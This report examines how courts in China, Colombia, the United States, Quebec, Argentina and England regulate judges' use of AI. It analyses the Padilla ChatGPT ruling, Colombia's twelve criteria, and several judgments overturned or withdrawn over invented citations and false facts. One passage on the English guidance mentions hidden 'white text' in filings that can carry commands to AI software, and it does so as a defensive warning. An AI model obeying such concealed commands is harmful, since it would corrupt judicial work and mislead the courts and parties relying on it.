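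### The 2022 Opinions

The main national rules are in the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). AI may assist but may not decide a case in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges and their supervisors may use its results only for reference, and whoever makes the decision is responsible for it.

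Every user may also decline AI help or stop using it at any time. In principle, a judge can refuse a drafting system and write the reasons by hand, though a heavy caseload may make that impractical. The right is weaker against a departure warning, because the user may be a supervisor and the judge cannot switch the warning off.

The transparency rules require courts to be able to explain, test and verify how a system collects data, interprets legal language and reaches its suggestions. Courts must also describe the system's abilities and limits in terms that users can understand. These requirements are hard to meet with a language model, because its developers often cannot explain why it produced a particular sentence. The requirements mainly serve the bodies that examine and register the software. The Blavatnik School of Government points out that the Opinions do not specify whether courts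 must tell litigants that they used AI.

The ethical requirements cover discrimination and privacy, and courts are to manage risks through ethics committees, compliance reviews and security assessments. Developers and courts must also build the Core Socialist Values into every stage of a system's development and use. These are the Communist Party's official values, which include equality, justice, patriotism and harmony.

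The Opinions are a policy guideline and set no penalties. Judges who misuse AI could still face discipline under the general law on judges, for example if gross negligence leads to a wrong judgment with serious consequences. But that law punishes individuals, so it would do little about a court that adopted an untested system.

### Statements and draft rules in 2026

On 9 March 2026, Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, told the national legislature that the courts would develop AI for trials steadily and cautiously. He said that AI would keep its assisting role and that only judges could bear judicial responsibility. This repeated the 2022 principle in a single sentence of a long report, and Zhang added no means of enforcing it. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) nevertheless called the statement a "red line" on AI in courtrooms.

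In November 2026, the Supreme People's Court held two meetings on more detailed draft Opinions that would regulate AI-assisted judging. According to the court, participants agreed that judges must lead, that quality must come before efficiency, and that the system must run inside the courts' internal network. The system is already being tested in some intermediate and local courts, and uses a model trained on laws, judicial interpretations and a large number of cases.

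Some participants wanted firmer rules. One proposed ethical tests before a system goes into use, monitoring while it runs and an objective assessment afterwards. Another wanted a separate chapter for the prohibitions, and a third asked the court to consult more front-line judges. The first proposal would fill the largest gap in the 2022 Opinions, especially if someone outside the court carried out the assessment.

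The court was still consulting on the draft in late November, so the 2022 guidance remained the main national policy. The new document might not be much more binding, since it would again take the form of Opinions. In September 2026, the court issued separate Opinions on how to decide lawsuits about AI, such as those over deepfakes or self-driving cars, but these do not govern how judges use AI themselves.

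### Consistency and political control

Sprick argues that systems like Faxin can carry official values into judgments without replacing judges. The Supreme People's Court controls the training data and chooses the developers, while national standards require AI to follow socialist values. A judge with a politically sensitive case may welcome the model's suggestion, because following it seems to spread the responsibility. Sprick thinks AI could extend authoritarian control across the whole legal system in this way.

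Sprick cites a judicial examination question in LawBench that asks which phrase does not belong to the "socialist rule of law". The correct answer is "openness and fairness". The official list contains a very similar phrase, "fairness and justice", so the question tests knowledge of the exact official wording and doesn't show a rejection of fairness. This makes the example weaker than it looks, but it still shows that a model can gain points for reciting doctrine, which is a poor measure of legal ability.

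The court defends a national system on grounds of consistency and efficiency. Chinese courts accepted 37.5 million cases in 2025, nearly 11% more than the year before. Local courts used to build separate systems that could not share data, and judges in different places applied different standards to similar disputes. Participants in the November meetings argued that a shared model, with the case database and official answers built in, would give people in every region judgments of the same quality. The court also says regions that had tried "one network" for more than six months had lower appeal rates than the national average. This is weak evidence for the platform, because those regions may have had lower rates before they tried it.

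Liu Guixiang, a judge of the Supreme People's Court, warned of bias, lack of transparency and privacy leaks (Yoo, 2025, *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*). A Chinese law professor whom Chen quotes was more worried that technology companies would erode the power of judges. Sprick's concern, by contrast, is about the state.

Both sides describe a central court shaping what thousands of judges read before they sign. Whether this is valuable depends on the case. Loan disputes are the largest group of civil cases, with 4.8 million in 2025, and borrowers benefit if the same contract leads to the same result everywhere. Central guidance could also help a judge resist pressure from local officials. But if a model favours the government when a farmer sues a city over confiscated land, it would do so in every province.

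Political influence on Chinese judges long predates AI. The courts openly accept the Party's leadership, senior judges review their colleagues' cases, and Finder describes the new national textbooks for judges as "politically correct and practically oriented". It is unclear how much a model adds to this influence, and Sprick does not identify a judgment that AI changed for political reasons. Researchers could look for such an effect by giving the model the same land dispute twice, once with a private company as the defendant and once with a city government, and comparing the drafts. To test the system now being piloted, they would need the court's permission, because it runs only on the courts' internal network.

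## Colombia: a ChatGPT-assisted ruling and the Constitutional Court's test

China's drafting systems are official projects, but the best-known Colombian case involved one judge using the free version of ChatGPT. In January 2023, two months after the chatbot's release, Juan Manuel Padilla, a labour judge in Cartagena, asked it four legal questions and printed the answers in a judgment. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the judgment in 2024 and ruled it valid because it found that Padilla had decided the case before he asked ChatGPT. The court also criticised how he had used it and ordered national rules for judges who use AI.

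### A child's therapy fees

The case was a tutela, a fast claim that anyone in Colombia can bring to protect a fundamental right. The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) uses changed names for the family. Blanca, a single mother without steady work, has a young son, Emilio, who is autistic and needs psychological, occupational and speech therapy. Their health insurer charged a share of the cost, plus a fee for each service to discourage unnecessary visits. In August 2022, Blanca asked the insurer to waive both charges. She also wanted it to pay for travel to the therapies, and later asked the court to guarantee complete treatment.

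The insurer replied that autism is not in itself a mental disability, so the exemption for disabled people did not apply, and that no doctor had ordered the transport. On 7 December 2022, a municipal court ruled mostly for Blanca. It ordered the insurer to cover travel to the therapies for Emilio and a companion, and to waive the fees for as long as his parents could not afford them. The court refused a general order for complete treatment because no doctor had prescribed it. The insurer appealed with the same arguments, and the appeal went to Padilla.

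### Four questions and four answers

Padilla upheld the ruling on 30 January 2023. In his judgment, he stated his conclusion, listed the relevant articles of the constitution, and described a 2016 Constitutional Court decision about another autistic boy whose insurer had charged the same fees. He found that the insurer had not disproved Blanca's poverty, and that the fees were therefore an obstacle to Emilio's care.

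That was enough to decide the appeal, but Padilla then cited a 2022 law promoting information technology in court proceedings and said he would use AI to "extend the arguments of the decision adopted". The four questions and answers followed.

| Padilla's question | ChatGPT's answer, in short | What was wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Is an autistic minor exempt from these fees for therapy? | Yes, under Law 1753 of 2015. | That law is a national development plan and does not govern the exemption. The answer also skips the insurer's argument about disability. |
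| Should courts grant tutela claims in these cases? | Probably, if the fee harms the child's right to health, but each case depends on its facts. | It cites no law or precedent. |
| Is the fee a barrier to health care? | Yes, in some cases, especially for poor families. | It repeats the claim that autistic children are exempt, again without a valid source. |
| Has the Constitutional Court ruled favourably in similar cases? | Yes, and its decisions bind all authorities. | It does not name a single decision. |

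ChatGPT's first answer was also too simple, because it treated the exemption as an automatic right for every autistic child. To decide whether Emilio was exempt, the Corte Constitucional relied on laws from 2011 and 2013 and a decree from 2022. One of the exemptions it applied requires a doctor to certify the disability and the family to belong to the poorest groups.

Padilla wrote that he had checked the information, and later repeated this under oath, but Law 1753 stayed in the signed judgment. A judge's assurance that they checked the output is therefore weak evidence that it is correct.

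Padilla's questions also favoured the outcome he had chosen, much like the echo that Liu and Li describe in Shenzhen. None of them tested the insurer's best argument. He used ChatGPT to add support to a part of the ruling that hardly needed it, and asked nothing about transport, where the ruling fell short. The order covered travel only to therapies, so Blanca still paid for trips to the neurologist, the psychiatrist and various tests. The Constitutional Court later extended it to all of Emilio's medical appointments.

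### Had the judge already decided?

The Constitutional Court chooses which tutela rulings to review. It did not select this one in April 2023, but it took the case that June after two of its judges and the national ombudsman pressed for a review. It then examined the use of ChatGPT on its own initiative.

Due process in Colombia includes the right to have a case decided by the judge the law assigns to it, and to receive genuine reasons for the decision. The Court therefore asked whether Padilla or the software had decided the appeal, and whether the reasons were his or a product of invention and bias. On 2 August 2024, a chamber of three judges found no breach. Padilla had stated his conclusion in the judgment before introducing ChatGPT, and he testified that he had decided by traditional methods and consulted the chatbot afterwards. The chamber accepted that he had weighed the evidence,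 applied the law and made the decision himself.

The Corte Constitucional still called Padilla's use of the tool improper. It found that he had protected the family's privacy by entering no personal data, but had fallen short on transparency and on responsibility, the latter partly because of the wrong law and the questions he asked. The Court held that a judge may ask a general chatbot for descriptive information, such as what autism is or which sources to consult, but not how to resolve a case, as Padilla did in his second question. It also doubted that such tools save time, because the judge has to search for the information and then verify it.

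To examine transparency, the Court had three of its staff put Padilla's questions to ChatGPT on 8 March 2024. One gave no context, one claimed to be a Colombian labour judge, and one claimed to be a law student. Without context, ChatGPT discussed countries in general and recommended asking the local health system. It told the supposed judge that the exemption could depend on the type of disability and the family's finances, and gave the supposed student a list of things to look up. None of the three got a plain "yes" to the first question or any mention of Law 1753. The Court concluded that context changes the answers, so Padilla had disclosed only part of how he used the tool.

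The experiment doesn't quite prove this. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question by chance, and each member of staff asked each question only once. The staff also used the software 13 months after Padilla did, and it may have changed in between. But if chance or an update explains the differences, a party who wants to contest an answer needs a full record of the original exchange even more, because nobody can reliably reproduce it.

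### Twelve criteria and two invented cases

The Court extended its ruling beyond the parties and set twelve criteria for courts that use AI:

- **Transparency:** show clearly where and how AI was used, so that the parties can contest it.
- **Responsibility:** understand the tool, justify using it and verify what it produces.
- **Privacy:** protect personal and sensitive data.
- **No replacement of human reasoning:** keep a human acting and answerable in every decision.
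- **Seriousness and verification:** scrutinise the tool's sources, limits and risks for the case at hand.
- **Risk prevention:** guard against inaccurate, outdated, invented or biased output.
- **Equality and fairness:** eliminate discrimination that comes from biased tools.
- **Human control:** let people challenge AI-assisted decisions before a human authority.
- **Ethical regulation:** develop standards of personal conduct for judges and staff.
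- **Good practice and collective standards:** follow the schemes that the judiciary adopts.
- **Continuous monitoring and adaptation:** keep up with changes in law, society and technology.
- **Suitability:** use technology that makes justice easier or quicker to obtain.

Suppose the rent dispute over the broken heating came before a Colombian judge called Rojas. She reads the file, decides that the tenant owes half the money and writes four pages of reasons. The tenant has no lawyer, so she wants the reasons to be in plain language. She removes the names and asks a tool approved for court use to rewrite the text. She then compares the two versions, notices that the tool left out the plumber's visit, and restores it. In a footnote, she names the tool and includes the instructions she gave it, and she puts the rewritten passages in italics.

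The criteria permit this. The reasoning is hers, the data is safe, she has verified the text, and the tenant can see what the tool did and appeal to a human court. The use is also suitable because it helps the tenant understand the ruling.

Judge Mora has the same case but has not read the file. He pastes all of it into a free chatbot, including a letter about the tenant's health, asks who should win, and signs the answer as his own reasons. The judiciary's governing council, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, wrote a summary of the ruling for the courts that lists four ways a judge who uses AI breaks the law: handing over reasoning that only a judge may do, hiding the use of AI, failing to verify the output rigorously, and failing to protect private data. Mora has done all four, and his judgment is invalid even if the chatbot reached the right result. But the tenant has no way of knowing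 that there is anything to challenge.

### The guidelines of December 2024

The Constitutional Court gave the Higher Council of the Judiciary four months to issue guidance. The council's guidelines, *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024), are dated 16 December. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Colombia* (2026), they are binding within the judiciary, which has about 38,000 staff and 6,500 courts.

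The council had surveyed court staff in July 2024. About 30% of those who replied had used AI at work, mostly free and commercial versions of generative tools, and almost 92% wanted guidelines. Many worried about data protection, reliability and bias. The agreement does not give the number of respondents, and staff interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, so the true share of users could be lower. Even so, Padilla's use of ChatGPT was probably less unusual than his decision to print its answers.

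The guidelines divide permitted uses into three groups. Judges and staff may use AI for administrative work such as emails, minutes and translations. They must review the output in detail when they use AI to search case law, transcribe hearings, draft procedural orders or polish the text of a decision. Special duties of transparency, accountability and privacy apply when a tool summarises facts and testimony, does calculations, helps with the reasons for a decision or simulates possible decisions in a specific case. Any other use of generative AI needs the council's approval.

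Judges may not use AI to assess evidence, scrutinise facts, make value judgments or solve legal problems. They must also avoid free versions of general chatbots, keep confidential data out of tools that share or reuse it, and not pass off generated text as their own. Beyond administrative work, they may not use tools whose training data sources or workings are hidden. A strict reading would exclude most commercial language models, since their developers rarely disclose their training data in full.

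The guidelines' permissions and prohibitions are hard to reconcile. A judge may simulate decisions in a pending case but may not use AI to solve a legal problem, although a simulated decision contains a solution. Another rule forbids giving reasons or making decisions "based exclusively" on a tool's answers, so Mora could add one sentence of his own about the plumber and argue that he had complied. The general principles still forbid replacing a judge's reasoning with AI, but a violation of that kind would be harder to prove.

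The rules on verification and disclosure are clearer. Judges must check that results are true, relevant and sufficient. If AI affects a substantive decision, the Higher Council of the Judiciary requires a record in the judgment or the case file that covers:

- the tool, the model and the company that provides it
- the date of use
- confirmation that the user read and accepted the terms of use
- the purpose, how the judge used the tool and the instructions given to it
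- the location of any generated text, set apart by quotation marks, bold, italics or similar.

This goes well beyond the guidance in England, where judges generally need not disclose such preparatory work. It would let Blanca's insurer see that Padilla had asked only questions that favoured her. But it is less reliable than an automatic usage log, because the judge compiles it and can leave out an awkward question or an answer that contradicted the ruling.

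### UNESCO's guidelines for courts

At the same time, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, was writing its own guidelines for using AI in courts and tribunals. According to a submission to the Corte Constitucional, the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá was developing them for the agency, and they would set out recommended and discouraged uses for judges, prosecutors, lawyers and researchers. In October 2024, the council formed an alliance with UNESCO, which commented on the Colombian rules and shared the principles it was preparing.

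The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice calls Colombia the first country to implement UNESCO's guidelines. Colombia adopted its rules in December 2024, before UNESCO's 2025 text, so the Colombian council must have worked from earlier versions. UNESCO can only advise national courts, but the council made such advice binding on its judges, with 15 principles that include human oversight, explainability and the protection of fundamental rights. It added the practical rules on permitted tasks and the record judges must keep.

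### Proving which came first

Padilla's judgment survived because the Court found that he had decided the case before using ChatGPT. That finding rests on the order of the judgment's sections and on his own testimony. The order shows how he presented his reasons, but not when he formed them. He could have questioned ChatGPT first, then written the sections on the constitution and the precedent and placed the chatbot's answers at the end, and the text would look the same. He also testified more than six months after the judgment, with an obvious interest in saying that he had decided first.

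He was probably telling the truth. A judge who wanted to hide his reliance on a chatbot would be unlikely to print the conversation, and both the municipal court's ruling and the 2016 precedent already supported the same outcome. An appeal court would have much less evidence of how the judge reached the decision if the case were closer and the judge less open.

Time stamps would help show whether a judge reached a decision before consulting AI. A chat history shows when the judge asked, and saved versions of the judgment show what it contained at that moment. Colombia's required record includes the date on which the judge used AI but not when the judge decided, so a judge could complete it honestly without revealing which came first. The courts could instead have judges enter a provisional outcome and a short reason before they open a drafting tool, much as Shenzhen's system logs the points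 at which judges make decisions. A hurried judge could still enter a guess, but would have to commit to it before using the tool.

The test also gives judges a reason not to disclose that they used AI. The Corte Constitucional observed that AI use had come to light only when judges declared it. Padilla's openness led to a long public review of his work. If he had pasted in the same answers without naming ChatGPT, probably nobody would have noticed.

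An appeal court could more easily set aside the generated text and ask whether the remaining reasons support the outcome. Padilla's reasons would, because the precedent and the family's poverty are enough. Mora would have no reasons left. This test works only if the judge has marked the generated text, and it cannot detect anchoring. A judge who sees a chatbot's answer first and then writes their own careful reasons for it would pass.

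### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

Colombian courts have since overturned several decisions for faults that are easier to prove. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes three from 2025:

- **False quotations.** In November, the Supreme Court of Justice set aside a decision by a tribunal in Sincelejo that had ended a case to enforce a debt or other obligation. The tribunal had attributed passages to Supreme Court rulings that did not contain them. The Supreme Court found a breach of due process and warned that the spread of AI makes checking sources more important.
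- **A conviction signed too early.** The Supreme Court annulled criminal proceedings because someone had prepared and signed a draft conviction before the closing arguments. It sent the case to a different judge and warned against templates and automated tools that anticipate the outcome.
- **Invented precedents.** In December, Bogotá's Superior Tribunal declared a conviction void because the judge had cited judgments that did not exist. It found that automated or AI-assisted drafting had produced them, treated this as handing over the judge's role, and ordered disciplinary referrals.

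In the second case, the timing was provable because a signed document predated a hearing. The other two depended on whether the sources were genuine, which anyone can check. Judges in other countries have also signed rulings with invented citations. Padilla's error was different because Law 1753 exists but does not govern the exemption, so someone has to read the law to catch the mistake.

It is unclear whether the Bogotá referrals led to any penalty. The guidelines had no sanctions of their own as of March 2026, so enforcement depends on appeals, ordinary discipline and data protection law. In a similar case in February 2026, the Supreme Court fined a lawyer 15 times the monthly minimum wage over a petition that cited invented authorities, and referred the matter to the disciplinary commission.

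These rulings also do not show how many judges follow the guidelines. Judges have told the Oxford researchers that they use ChatGPT and Copilot unofficially to draft and summarise, and training was still not mandatory in March 2026. The Constitutional Court had urged the council to find out which decisions involved AI. The council's technology unit must gather information from users and report on trends, but the guidelines do not require it to sample judgments. It could search a year of judgments and case files for the required record, then survey judges anonymously on how often they had used AI for substantive decisions. If far more judges reported using it than had disclosed it, the council would know that the disclosure rule was failing.

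## Signed rulings with invented text in the United States, Quebec and Argentina

Padilla included the questions he asked ChatGPT in his judgment, so readers could look for mistakes. In four other cases, the judges disclosed nothing and someone else had to find the faulty text. Two are orders that US federal judges issued in the summer of 2025. The others are a robbery conviction in the Argentine province of Chubut and a Quebec judgment for more than $120 million. Nobody has established whether AI was involved in the Quebec case.

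### An intern's research in New Jersey

Shareholders of the drug company CorMedix sued it in federal court, and on 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss the lawsuit. Senator Charles Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, later wrote to the judge listing errors in his ruling. The opinion attributed two public statements to the defendants that do not appear in the sources it cited. One was that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". Shareholder lawsuits often depend on what a company told investors, so an invented statement like this could help decide one.

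The opinion also attributed quotations to earlier rulings that did not contain them, and said courts had let other lawsuits proceed when those courts had dismissed them. One New York case that Neals cited could not be found, according to *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed* in Today's General Counsel.

CorMedix's lawyer, Andrew Lichtman, set out the errors in a letter to the court on 22 July. The ABA Journal reports that the company was not asking Neals to reconsider the decision. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day, and on 19 August he issued a new one with the same result. In the three weeks that the first opinion stood, shareholders suing Outlook Therapeutics cited it in support of their case. They stopped relying on it after the defence pointed out its inaccuracies.

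Neals (2025) explained in an October letter that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research. The intern had no permission, told nobody, and broke the rules of both the judge's chambers and the law school. Drafts in these chambers normally go through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, but this early draft went onto the court's public docket by mistake before any of that review. The losing side's lawyer caught the problem by reading the opinion.

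### A clerk's draft in Mississippi

On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency order, against a new Mississippi law on diversity programmes. In a letter to Wingate, Grassley (2025) wrote that the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not in the case, misquoted the law, and made factual claims that the evidence did not support. It also relied on declarations (sworn written statements) from four people who appear nowhere in the case. Emergency orders often depend on such statements because there has been no time for a trial.

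Both sides noticed the errors. The Clarke County Tribune reports that the state attorney general's office consulted the plaintiffs and then asked Wingate to correct the order. He replaced it the next day, 23 July, with a version that kept the original date. The state then asked him to preserve the first version on the public docket and clarify what had happened. Wingate refused on 1 August, calling the mistakes "clerical" and saying that no further explanation was warranted.

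In October, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile public information from the docket as a basis for the draft. As in New Jersey, an early draft went onto the docket without the usual review. Perplexity retrieves sources before it answers, so the case also shows that retrieval doesn't stop a model from inventing things, although Wingate did not specify which documents the tool had found.

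Wingate used "clerical" to mean that his chambers had failed to confirm some information but that the core legal reasoning and the result were sound. Under that definition, citing four invented witnesses is a clerical error if the judge would have ruled the same way without them. Wingate's court was stricter with lawyers. In September, a magistrate judge handling another of his cases ordered a lawyer to explain under oath how nonexistent authorities had got into a brief.

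### What the judges told the Senate

Grassley wrote to both judges on 6 October 2025. He asked which tools they or their staff had used, whether anyone had entered confidential information, what had caused each error, and why the original orders were no longer public. The judges replied through Robert Conrad, director of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. Both said no one had entered confidential information into the software.

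Their letters share several nearly identical sentences, and both refer to "a draft that should have never been docketed". The judges were probably working from a shared text, so their accounts are not fully independent. Neither judge explained who had posted the draft or whether he had read it first. An accidental upload is a filing problem, but it would be much more serious if the judge had read the Mississippi draft and missed the wrong parties.

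Grassley also complained that the August opinion in the CorMedix case never mentioned the one it replaced. Neals pointed to a footnote that describes the earlier opinion as a preliminary draft issued inadvertently. The footnote does not mention false quotations or ChatGPT.

Both judges changed how their chambers work. Neals replaced a spoken ban on generative AI with a written one and strengthened the review of opinions. The intern had already ignored the spoken ban, so the stronger review is probably the more useful change. The ban's scope is also hard to define, since Neals exempts ordinary research tools with built-in AI because users cannot avoid it, and his citation checker contains AI too.

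Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him. Staff must also print each cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. Printing the cases would have exposed the missing New York case in Neals's opinion. The errors that Grassley listed in Wingate's own order concerned the parties, the statute and the evidence, so only the second clerk could have caught them, by comparing the draft with the case file.

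In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, Grassley praises the two judges for admitting their mistakes and calls for permanent rules. He repeated that call in a speech on the Senate floor, according to the committee.

### Interim guidance for the federal courts

The judiciary had sent interim guidance to all federal judges and staff on 31 July 2025, eight days after the two withdrawals. An advisory task force set up earlier that year had written it, so the timing may be a coincidence. In a letter to the Senate, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) summarises its main recommendations:

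- Do not delegate core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI.
- Take extreme caution when using AI on new legal questions.
- Review and independently verify everything AI produces.
- Consider whether to disclose the use of AI, and to whom.
- Consider defining, in each court, the tasks for which staff may use approved tools.

The guidance reminds judges and staff that they are accountable for work done with AI, but it only makes suggestions and leaves the details to each court. It would probably not have prevented either incident, because both chambers already required more checking than it recommends and issued the drafts without that checking. A docket system that blocked publication of an opinion until the judge confirmed the review would have addressed that failure more directly.

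It is unclear how often such failures happen. The Administrative Office does not systematically track cases in which judges act against lawyers over AI in court filings, and it did not mention any count of faulty rulings by judges. The closest figures come from the Northwestern University survey, which measured judges' use of AI but not the resulting errors. Over 60% of the federal judges who replied had used generative AI in their work, and about 22% used it weekly or daily.

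"Over 60%" of 112 replies means at least 68 judges. The share of the whole sample that had ever used AI could range from about 14%, if none of the 390 judges who did not reply had used it, to about 91%, if all of them had. The true share is probably well inside that range, but the survey alone is not enough to determine it.

The question was also broad, so a judge who once tried an AI search counts the same as one who drafts with a chatbot. Judges can only report the use they know about, so in June 2025 Neals could have answered honestly but mistakenly that nobody in his chambers was using ChatGPT.

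### Quebec: Supreme Court cases that may not exist

In March 2026, the Montreal newspaper La Presse reported on a commercial fraud case in which the Quebec Superior Court had ordered the defendants to pay more than $120 million. National Magazine's *Where’s the source for this?* says the defendants have appealed and allege that the judgment cites invented decisions of the Supreme Court of Canada. It calls this the first alleged case of problematic AI content in a Canadian court decision.

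The link to AI remains an allegation. Wrong references do not prove that anyone used a chatbot, because people also make such mistakes. Wingate's letter about accuracy twice gives the wrong year in the Mississippi case number, and a footnote in Grassley's letter to Neals names Wingate as the judge in the CorMedix case. These mistakes refer to real cases and people, but a citation to a Supreme Court decision that never existed is much harder to explain as a typing error. Even then, a judge can copy an invented citation from a lawyer's brief without using a chatbot.

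The origin of the citations may not matter much to the appeal. The defendants do not need to show how a cited decision got into the judgment to show that it does not exist. The harder question for the appeal court is whether the remaining reasons still support an order to pay $120 million.

If the allegation is right, the judge failed to do the most basic check, looking up a cited case before signing, and the losing side again caught the error. Months after the report, Quebec's courts jointly adopted guidelines for judges, according to CFJC Today.

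### Chubut: a chatbot's line left in a conviction

In June 2025, Judge Richeri, sitting alone in the Patagonian town of Esquel, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for breaking into a flat and stealing 2,000 pesos and 400 dollars. The prosecution relied on footage from nearby security cameras. The defence objected that it had seen no official record of how the police had extracted the footage. It also objected to an expert's comparison of the images with the accused, because the report was dated later than the date given in the notice to the defence.

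Richeri rejected both objections in part IV of the ruling. A line of Spanish just above that part translates as "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

The defence lawyer appealed over the evidence and the sentence but did not mention this line. The three appeal judges found it when they read the ruling to answer the defence's arguments. Judge Carina Estefanía wrote in *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, 2025) that without the line the court would never have discovered that Richeri had used AI.

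Another appeal judge, Martín Zacchino, noticed a more serious problem than the leftover line. Part IV refers to the video, the main evidence against the accused, as "presented and reproduced" in court. The prosecutors never played it at the trial, and the defence had complained about exactly this. It is unclear whether the chatbot or Richeri introduced the false statement.

Richeri announced his verdict aloud at the end of the trial and promised written reasons later, which is better evidence that the outcome came before the written reasons than anything in Padilla's case. But he mentioned the two objections only briefly in court, so part IV was the only real explanation of why he rejected them. The appeal judges could not tell whether he had asked the software to tidy up his own text or to work out the answer. He had not recorded which tool he used or what he asked it, and the request for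 a version "without citations" had removed any sources.

The province's rules, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025), date from 1 April, two months before the conviction. They require people to review what AI generates, protect personal data and make the decisions themselves. The appeal judges took the real names in part IV as a sign that Richeri had also entered personal data. On 15 October 2025, they unanimously annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial before a different judge.

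The prosecutors challenged this, and on 13 March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed it in *Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. The court held that an annulment requires substantial damage to a constitutional guarantee or concrete harm to a party. Breaking the AI rules is a breach of duty but does not automatically make a ruling invalid. Courts review the reasons a judge gives, and the deliberation behind them is secret, so a judge does not have to list the materials that went into it. The court sent the case to a new appeal panel to decide the defence's original arguments.

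The highest court has a point that nobody expects judges to list every book or colleague they consult, but an AI system, unlike a book, can write part of the ruling. The decision also requires the accused to show harm, which is difficult because the judge keeps the instructions and earlier versions that might reveal it. The highest court did not discuss the false statement about the video, but the new panel still could, because the defence had raised the missing video in its appeal.

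Richeri's own final reading failed as a check in Chubut. According to Zacchino, he had no subordinate staff to delegate to, so there was probably no second reader. The appeal court caught the problem when it read the ruling, but only because the accused had appealed about something else.

### What a party can obtain

| Remedy | Case | Result for the party |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal by the same judge | New Jersey and Mississippi | A corrected text, after four weeks in one case and one day in the other |
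| Annulment | Chubut | A new trial before another judge, until the highest court reversed the annulment five months later |
| Appeal on the merits | Quebec | A chance to have a higher court examine the reasons and the $120 million order |
| Complaint about the judge's conduct | Chubut | No change to the conviction and no penalty for the judge |

Withdrawing a ruling is quick and takes little work, but it depends on a judge who has already ruled for one side. Neals reached the same result again. Wingate replaced his order within a day, which was probably enough time to correct the text but not to reconsider the decision. A party who thinks the errors affected the outcome would do better with a different judge, as the first Chubut appeal court ordered.

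In a second Quebec case, the Superior Court set aside a ruling by an arbitrator, a private decision-maker who rules on a dispute in place of a court. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), the arbitrator had rejected a claim for millions against a public health institution, and the losing side then showed that the written reasons cited court decisions and legal sources that did not exist. Taylor Wessing presents this as a ruling against the improper use of AI. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* gives a narrower reading, in which the court set the award aside because the arbitrator had relied on invented authorities, and the use of AI was not itself the issue.

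The narrower reading fits the other cases better. Bogotá's Superior Tribunal also voided a conviction because the ruling cited judgments that did not exist, while the Chubut annulment, which rested mainly on unexplained AI use, was overturned. These are only a few decisions from different legal systems, but a party who suspects that a chatbot wrote a ruling will probably have more success challenging it by finding a false source or fact than by objecting to the use of AI.

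A complaint about a judge's conduct does not change the ruling. Three lawyers accused Richeri of misconduct, and the province's judicial council shelved the complaint in November 2026. Diario Jornada's *El Consejo de la Magistratura archivó la denuncia contra el juez Richeri* (2026) reports that the council's investigator found no evidence to justify removal proceedings or any other sanction.

The Senate inquiry produced the explanation that Wingate had refused to give the state of Mississippi, but it did not give the parties a remedy either. It followed national press coverage, which few cases attract.

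### Litigants without lawyers

The parties found the errors in New Jersey, in Mississippi and in the Quebec arbitration, and they raised concerns about the $120 million judgment. All four disputes involved large sums or a state law. This pattern probably reflects where people look for errors more than where errors occur. National Magazine similarly notes that a research count of 249 cases of fictitious citations, mostly in parties' own submissions, includes only those that judges or other decision-makers noticed and wrote about.

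A litigant without a lawyer can catch some of these mistakes. Someone who attended the hearing would notice if the judgment named a stranger as a defendant or quoted words they never said. The tenant in the rent dispute would know that no plumber had testified. But the tenant is unlikely to look up a precedent, and even less likely to discover that a real case had the opposite outcome to the one the judgment describes. That takes legal research, and a lawyer could easily charge more for it than the 450 euros at stake. The tenant may also assume that a judge's citations are correct.

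In explaining why they had removed the faulty orders, Neals and Wingate both mentioned that litigants without lawyers might cite them by mistake. The concern is reasonable, but a clear warning on the first page would also have addressed it, and removing the text makes it harder for the public to learn what went wrong. The clerks' offices keep copies of both orders under record-retention rules, and each order is also attached to a later submission in its case.

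Courts could take over part of the lawyers' role by having staff check the citations in every ruling before issuing it, starting with cases in which one side has no lawyer. This would catch invented precedents with little effort, but it would not have caught the claim that a video was played in Esquel, which someone could disprove only by checking the trial record.

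## Guidance for judges in England and Wales, Quebec and elsewhere

Many courts try to prevent errors like these with written guidance on how judges may use AI. England and Wales has had guidance since December 2023, which allows AI for much preparatory work. Quebec's courts announced joint guidelines in September 2026, months after the press report about the $120 million judgment, and advise against almost any use connected to a decision. Under both, judges are responsible for everything in the rulings they sign. The two differ on how far AI may be involved in drafting a judgment, partly because judges disagree about whether someone who has not written the reasons has fully decided the case.

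### England and Wales: the guidance

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's current *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) applies to judges, tribunal members, and their clerks, assistants and other support staff. Including support staff is sensible, since an intern and a law clerk did the AI research behind the faulty orders in New Jersey and Mississippi.

The judiciary has revised the guidance twice. The April 2025 version added advice on misinformation, bias and the quality of training data. It also introduced Copilot Chat, a private Microsoft chatbot that judges use through their official accounts, as New Law Journal reported. The October 2025 version added warnings about confidentiality and "white text", according to Hogan Lovells' *Judicial AI guidance updated*. White text on a white page can hide commands to AI software in a filing, a risk that Shenzhen's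 guidelines also cover.

The guidance lists summarising long texts, preparing presentations and administrative work as potentially useful tasks. It does not recommend AI for legal analysis, or for legal research except to recall material the judge would recognise as correct. Drafting the reasons for a judgment appears on neither list. It fits best under legal analysis, but a judge who had already done the analysis and wanted it written up could argue otherwise.

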